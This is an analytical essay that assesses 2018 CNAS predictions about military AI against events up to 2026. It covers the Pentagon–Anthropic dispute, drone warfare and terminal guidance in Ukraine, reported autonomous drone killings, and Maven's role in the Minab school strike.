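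But a country can buy parts of such a system. Feldstein says Israel's signals intelligence service intercepted more Palestinian phone calls than its own servers could hold, so it stored the recordings on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and Ireland. A rich country on good terms with American technology companies could also rent servers, but it would find it harder to rent surveillance networks or hire experienced commanders.

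### Invention and adoption

*Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2018, argued that a country's power would depend as much on how its government used AI as on the technology itself. Its best evidence was historical, including the example of the aircraft carrier.

Horowitz later faced this problem at the Pentagon, where he helped to drive Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. He told Schneider that redirecting 0.05% of the defence budget to the first part of the programme took more than 40 briefings to Congress. He worried that American companies would lead in AI while their government lagged in using it, and that China might "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". He was defending his own programme, but his account of the budget process is specific and matches his 2018 warning.

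Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, reaches a similar conclusion in a Carnegie study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. He examined autonomous drones as a case study and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He found that the American military still uses AI mostly in narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. He blames entrenched habits, slow political and bureaucratic processes, and a weakened industrial base. A war with China would remove many of these barriers, but perhaps too late. The United States would need substitutes for Chinese drone parts, and those substitutes do not yet exist. Its forces would also have to change their doctrine and training while fighting.

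Drones are among the hardest cases, as Steckler acknowledges, and software alone is easier to adopt. His evidence shows that adoption is slow, but not that it will decide who is more powerful. That claim is plausible but still untested for AI. Showing it would require a case in which a country with worse AI used it better and gained an advantage over a country with better AI. There has been no such case between the United States and China. So far the United States leads in invention, and Feldstein thinks that no other military could match the targeting system it used in its war with Iran.

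### Companies that can refuse

The CNAS paper credited China with "a significant edge" in public-private cooperation. Chinese policy deliberately joined civilian and military technology, while the Pentagon and Silicon Valley often distrusted each other. Their cooperation could be fragile. In June 2018, Google decided not to renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven after its employees protested.

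The clearest recent test is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026).

The courts have split. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic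 asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both sides have a serious argument. A military does not want a supplier it depends on to decide which missions are acceptable, or to be able to alter the product. A company that thinks its model is unsuitable for choosing human targets has good reason to say so before it signs a contract. If the government can punish it for saying so, other companies may be less willing to bid.

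The dispute supports the July authors' view that cooperation is difficult in the United States, but it does not show that China has gained from cooperating more closely. The distrust of 2018 has faded in much of the industry, and Klonick and colleagues name Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir among the companies whose technology now supports military targeting. China's approach also has a drawback that the July authors did not discuss. When civilian companies work closely with the army, foreign governments have more reason to deny chips to all of them.

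### What became of the recommendations

The United States has acted on several of the July authors' main recommendations. There is no sign that the CNAS papers were the cause.

Scharre and Horowitz wanted a national strategy. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, and his second administration published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. Steckler quotes the plan's requirement that the armed forces "aggressively adopt" AI. The Pentagon followed with its own strategy in January 2026.

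**Export limits** have gone furthest. The July paper gave them only half a sentence, calling for restrictions on "sensitive technologies" without singling out chips. In the same sentence, it called for reform of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. Trump signed that reform into law 19 days after the paper appeared, but Congress had been working on it for months.

The record on **safety research** is weaker. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, then dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. The July paper also called for "red teams", which attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test AI tools before deployment. In 2026 Steckler was still urging the Pentagon to invest in red teams and warning it against cutting deeply into its testing capacity.

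On international norms, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, which is not legally binding but has been endorsed by dozens of countries. The July paper had suggested working with "like-minded allies", but in September 2026 the United States also announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

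Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

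## Drones, autonomous weapons and the speed of war

Scharre and Horowitz wrote almost nothing about drones in their June 2018 CNAS primer. They name only one, the experimental American X-47B, and mention it because it could land more precisely than a human pilot.

The CNAS applications paper of July 2018 goes further, though only in a few paragraphs. It says that robots, swarms and autonomous systems "have the potential to increase the pace of combat", particularly where machines compete with other machines, as in cyberspace or radio jamming. It also predicts that non-state groups and individuals will use the technology, and that AI will become "increasingly important for command and control" as battles grow too fast for people to follow.

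Whether Scharre and Horowitz were right depends partly on what counts as a drone. In 2025, Horowitz complained to Schneider that people use the word for cruise missiles, loitering munitions, surveillance aircraft and aircraft that launch weapons. Five narrower terms help distinguish the claims.

| Term | Meaning | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person steers it all the way | A person |
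| Terminal guidance | Software steers a drone or missile over the last stretch | Usually a person, before the software takes over |
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action | Software |
| Swarm | Many drones that coordinate with one another | Either |
| Precise mass | Accurate weapons made cheaply enough to use in large numbers | Either |

### Ukraine's drones are numerous and mostly piloted

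Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones account for over 95% of the Ukrainian army's strikes, according to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. ArmyInform, a Ukrainian military news agency, puts Russian casualties from attack drones at 302,000 between January and late October, or about 1,000 a day, in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Both figures come from one side in the war, and neither is the share of casualties that drones cause, since one strike may wound several soldiers and another nobody.

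The supply of drones is growing fast. By October 2026, Ukraine's defence procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The headline is wrong because growth to 3.7 times the old level is a rise of 270%, and because the figure measures deliveries to one agency, not factory production. President Zelensky, citing Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, said Russia plans to spend $12 billion on drones and loitering munitions next year, as Fratsyvir (2026) reported in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*.

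These numbers are good evidence of precise mass but weak evidence about AI. The July paper predicted that AI would let military robots take on harder tasks in more places. Drones came to dominate the battlefield in Ukraine, but Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that people still controlled most of them remotely.

The war in Ukraine is a poor test of the claim about non-state groups, because both armies belong to states, but drone prices support it. Powers reports that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, funds interceptor drones that cost less than $2,000 each. A non-state group would not need a state's budget to buy such weapons.

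### What terminal guidance changes

Many of Ukraine's strike drones are "first-person view" drones, whose pilots wear goggles that show the drone's camera feed. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so a jammer near the target can cut the pilot off just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the radio link still works. Software on the drone then recognises the target in the video and steers towards it without the link.

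Ukrainian operators told Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, that average pilots hit their targets perhaps 15–20% of the time, and elite pilots up to 70–75%. Joshi, who spoke to Schneider alongside Horowitz in 2025, added that companies building AI guidance for the last few hundred metres, and in some cases the last two kilometres, were seeing hit rates above 80%.

The table shows what this would mean for 100 drones, assuming for illustration that every drone costs $1,000.

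| Who or what flies the last stretch | Hits per 100 drones | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15–20 | $5,000–6,700 |
| Elite pilot | 70–75 | $1,330–1,430 |
| AI terminal guidance | 80 | $1,250 |

If guided and piloted drones cost the same, each hit with AI guidance costs a quarter to a fifth as much as one by an average pilot. A guided drone could therefore cost four times as much and still be at least as good a buy. Compared with an elite pilot, the saving is only about 6–13%. The main benefit is that an army no longer needs many elite pilots, since Joshi said that people could learn to use the guided drones in about 30 minutes. The June primer called this effect "embedded expertise", meaning that automation lets less skilled people perform almost as well as experts, and gave tax software as its example.

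Joshi's figures are rough and may not measure the same thing. The rate for pilots seems to count every drone they launch. If the 80% covers only drones that get close enough for the software to take over, the true advantage is smaller. For example, if half were lost on the way, 100 guided drones would score 40 hits, which is still at least twice as many as average pilots would score with 100 drones.

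Horowitz said the case for using autonomy to beat jamming had been obvious for decades but theoretical until the war in Ukraine. The June primer mentions that autonomous robots can work without a reliable link to people, but its example is underwater gliders that survey the ocean. The July paper suggests a different remedy for jamming, in which two AI systems train against each other, one sending signals and the other jamming them, until the sender finds signals that get through. Terminal guidance avoids the problem because it needs no signal when jamming is at its worst.

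### Where are the swarms?

Joshi told Horowitz that his readers often asked what had happened to the drone swarms they had been promised. Horowitz replied that swarms may be a bad idea because the drones have to communicate, and an enemy can jam or hack their messages. This brings back the weakness that autonomy was meant to remove. He described a form of precise mass without swarming, in which one person oversees perhaps 50 weapons, and each flies its last two kilometres alone without ever contacting the others.

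Scharre still thinks swarms will matter, but not soon. He told 80,000 Hours that a shift to swarming was likely "over the next several decades". In his view, 10,000 drones that each find a target independently are very different from 10,000 that cooperate. A swarm could attack from several directions at once, repair gaps in its communications network and react to the enemy faster than human commanders could. Armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies largely because no commander can direct 10,000 soldiers individually, but software might not have that limit.

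Horowitz and Scharre differ mostly in emphasis. Horowitz was explaining why an army under heavy jamming might not want a swarm today, while Scharre was describing what a swarm could do if it worked. Much depends on whether drones can communicate in a way an enemy cannot block, so the July proposal to train AI to defeat jamming may matter more for swarms than for single drones. Governments are still working on AI drone swarms. Powers notes that Britain signed a deal with Ukraine for battlefield data to help develop them.

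The July paper said only that swarms had "the potential" to speed up combat, so the absence of swarms does not prove it wrong. But a reader who took it to mean that swarms would arrive before cheap piloted drones would have prepared for the wrong one first.

### Drones that choose their own targets

In 2026, journalists reported two cases in which autonomous drones sent out to attack had killed people. Autonomous weapons in the broad sense were already in use. Scharre points out that American warships have long had a mode in which the defence system, once the crew has switched it on, detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself.

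The earlier killings reportedly took place in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described them in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, used onboard AI to search for targets and attacked with no human involved in the final decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that at least two soldiers died. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill "everything that will be found there in this particular area" (quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). His company has not repeated the trial.

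The only source for the claim is a man whose company makes drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The drones sent back no video, so they left no record of what they hit. The claim is plausible because the technology existed in 2024, but it remains unproven.

There is more evidence for the other case. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported in August that AI alone had been controlling the drone. According to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of that drone and of others used against the city, and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the civilians had been flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals.

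The experts found Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The computer in the drone that struck the petrol station was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that the experts said showed what kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise. They think that an operator sent the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then searched for a target, such as a propane tank.

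This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are at war with Russia. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, called the chips the best evidence so far that Russia is experimenting with AI. Her claim is more cautious than saying that AI chose to kill three people.

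The software probably did not choose the people who were killed. Digi.no reports that the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station. If the experts are right, the drone was searching for a fuel tank and killed people who happened to be nearby. The drones in Kokhanovskyy's account, by contrast, were meant to kill anyone they found.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who treats both cases as fact, argues that such weapons leave a gap in the law. International criminal law requires human intent, and the operators at Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim". He wants a binding treaty that also makes the companies that build such weapons liable. The gap seems narrower at Zaporizhzhia than he suggests, because somebody sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and a court could judge that decision regardless of what steered the drone. The gap would be wider for a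 weapon sent to search a large area, where the person who launched it might have no idea who was there.

Both cases also fit Horowitz's answer about swarms, because in each the attackers seem to have used several autonomous drones at once without making them a swarm. Some reports call the ten drones near Bakhmut a swarm, but there is no evidence that they coordinated with one another. The drones at Zaporizhzhia flew as a group in radio silence.

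### Faster targeting in the war on Iran

The best test of the claim about command is the American campaign against Iran, which lasted from 28 February to 8 April 2026. Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, or about 330 a day. The pace alone does not show what AI contributed, since a large air force with enough bombs can strike quickly without it.

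Maven provides more direct evidence. In 2018 it was still only sorting images from drone video. The July paper suggested that AI could one day combine several sources of intelligence and point people to "items of interest". By 2026, Maven was recommending targets. With its help, work on lists of proposed targets that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This fits Scharre's *Foreign Policy* account of the war.

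The July paper was right that AI would speed up command, but it also claimed that faster processing would let commanders "better understand a rapidly changing battlespace". The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, on the first day of the war, is a reason not to assume that faster processing brings better understanding.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School with two cruise missiles. It reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

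Most of what is known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Maven then recommended it as a target, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted the system's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

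*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays further details from American media about the strike on an Iranian primary school. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

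None of this shows that AI caused the strike. Human planners working from the same records might have chosen the same building, though slower work would have left more time to check the choice. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon began its investigation in March but had not published the findings by late October. By then, Bloomberg had reported that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections.

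If the officials' account is right, the June primer described this kind of failure well. Scharre and Horowitz warned that accidents can happen even when an AI system works perfectly, if its users misunderstand its limits. They thought the danger was greater in national security, where a system's users are often not its designers. At Minab, the users apparently expected a check that the manufacturer did not think it was providing.

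### Does AI help the stronger side?

Scharre argues in Foreign Affairs that the United States is losing its technological dominance. It once had long leads in stealth and precision-guided weapons, but he does not expect it to have a similar lead in drones and AI. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the war. Its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and hit several radars, and seven American service members died. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government still held power and controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

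The drone part of this argument is convincing. Iran could not challenge the American air force in the sky, but it could still fire more than 100 drones a day. This is precise mass used by the weaker side, and it supports the July paper's claim that robotic weapons would spread widely.

The war is weaker evidence about AI. The United States had the better targeting system but still fell short of its aims. That may be because AI gives less of an advantage than its supporters hope, or because bombing alone rarely brings down a government, even with well-chosen targets. Scharre's figures also do not show how many of Iran's drones used AI, and a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without it.

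### In use before the weaknesses were fixed

In their June 2018 CNAS primer, Scharre and Horowitz warned officials not to assume that responsible users would wait for AI's weaknesses to be fixed before using it. They argued that people had kept using computers after serious hacks because computers were too useful to give up, and that AI would be just as attractive. They called this the "capability-vulnerability tradeoff".

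Scharre and Horowitz were right that militaries would use AI despite its flaws. The American military relied on Maven in a major war even though its image recognition had done badly in unfamiliar terrain during development, and both sides in Ukraine have put machine vision into weapons. This was a fairly safe prediction, since armies have always used imperfect weapons. The primer was worse at predicting which weaknesses would cause harm. It worried most about deliberate deception, such as an enemy making a tank look like a school bus, but the error at Minab came from an old database entry that listed a school as a military base.

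Armies have held back to some extent on autonomous weapons. Meduza reports that until this year, they had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets a person had already chosen. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

That restraint may not last. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that official policy does not require humans "in the loop". Senior American officers want to keep them there, he said, but what works in battle will ultimately decide whether they do. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous attack drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets, in Crimea, according to Fedorov.
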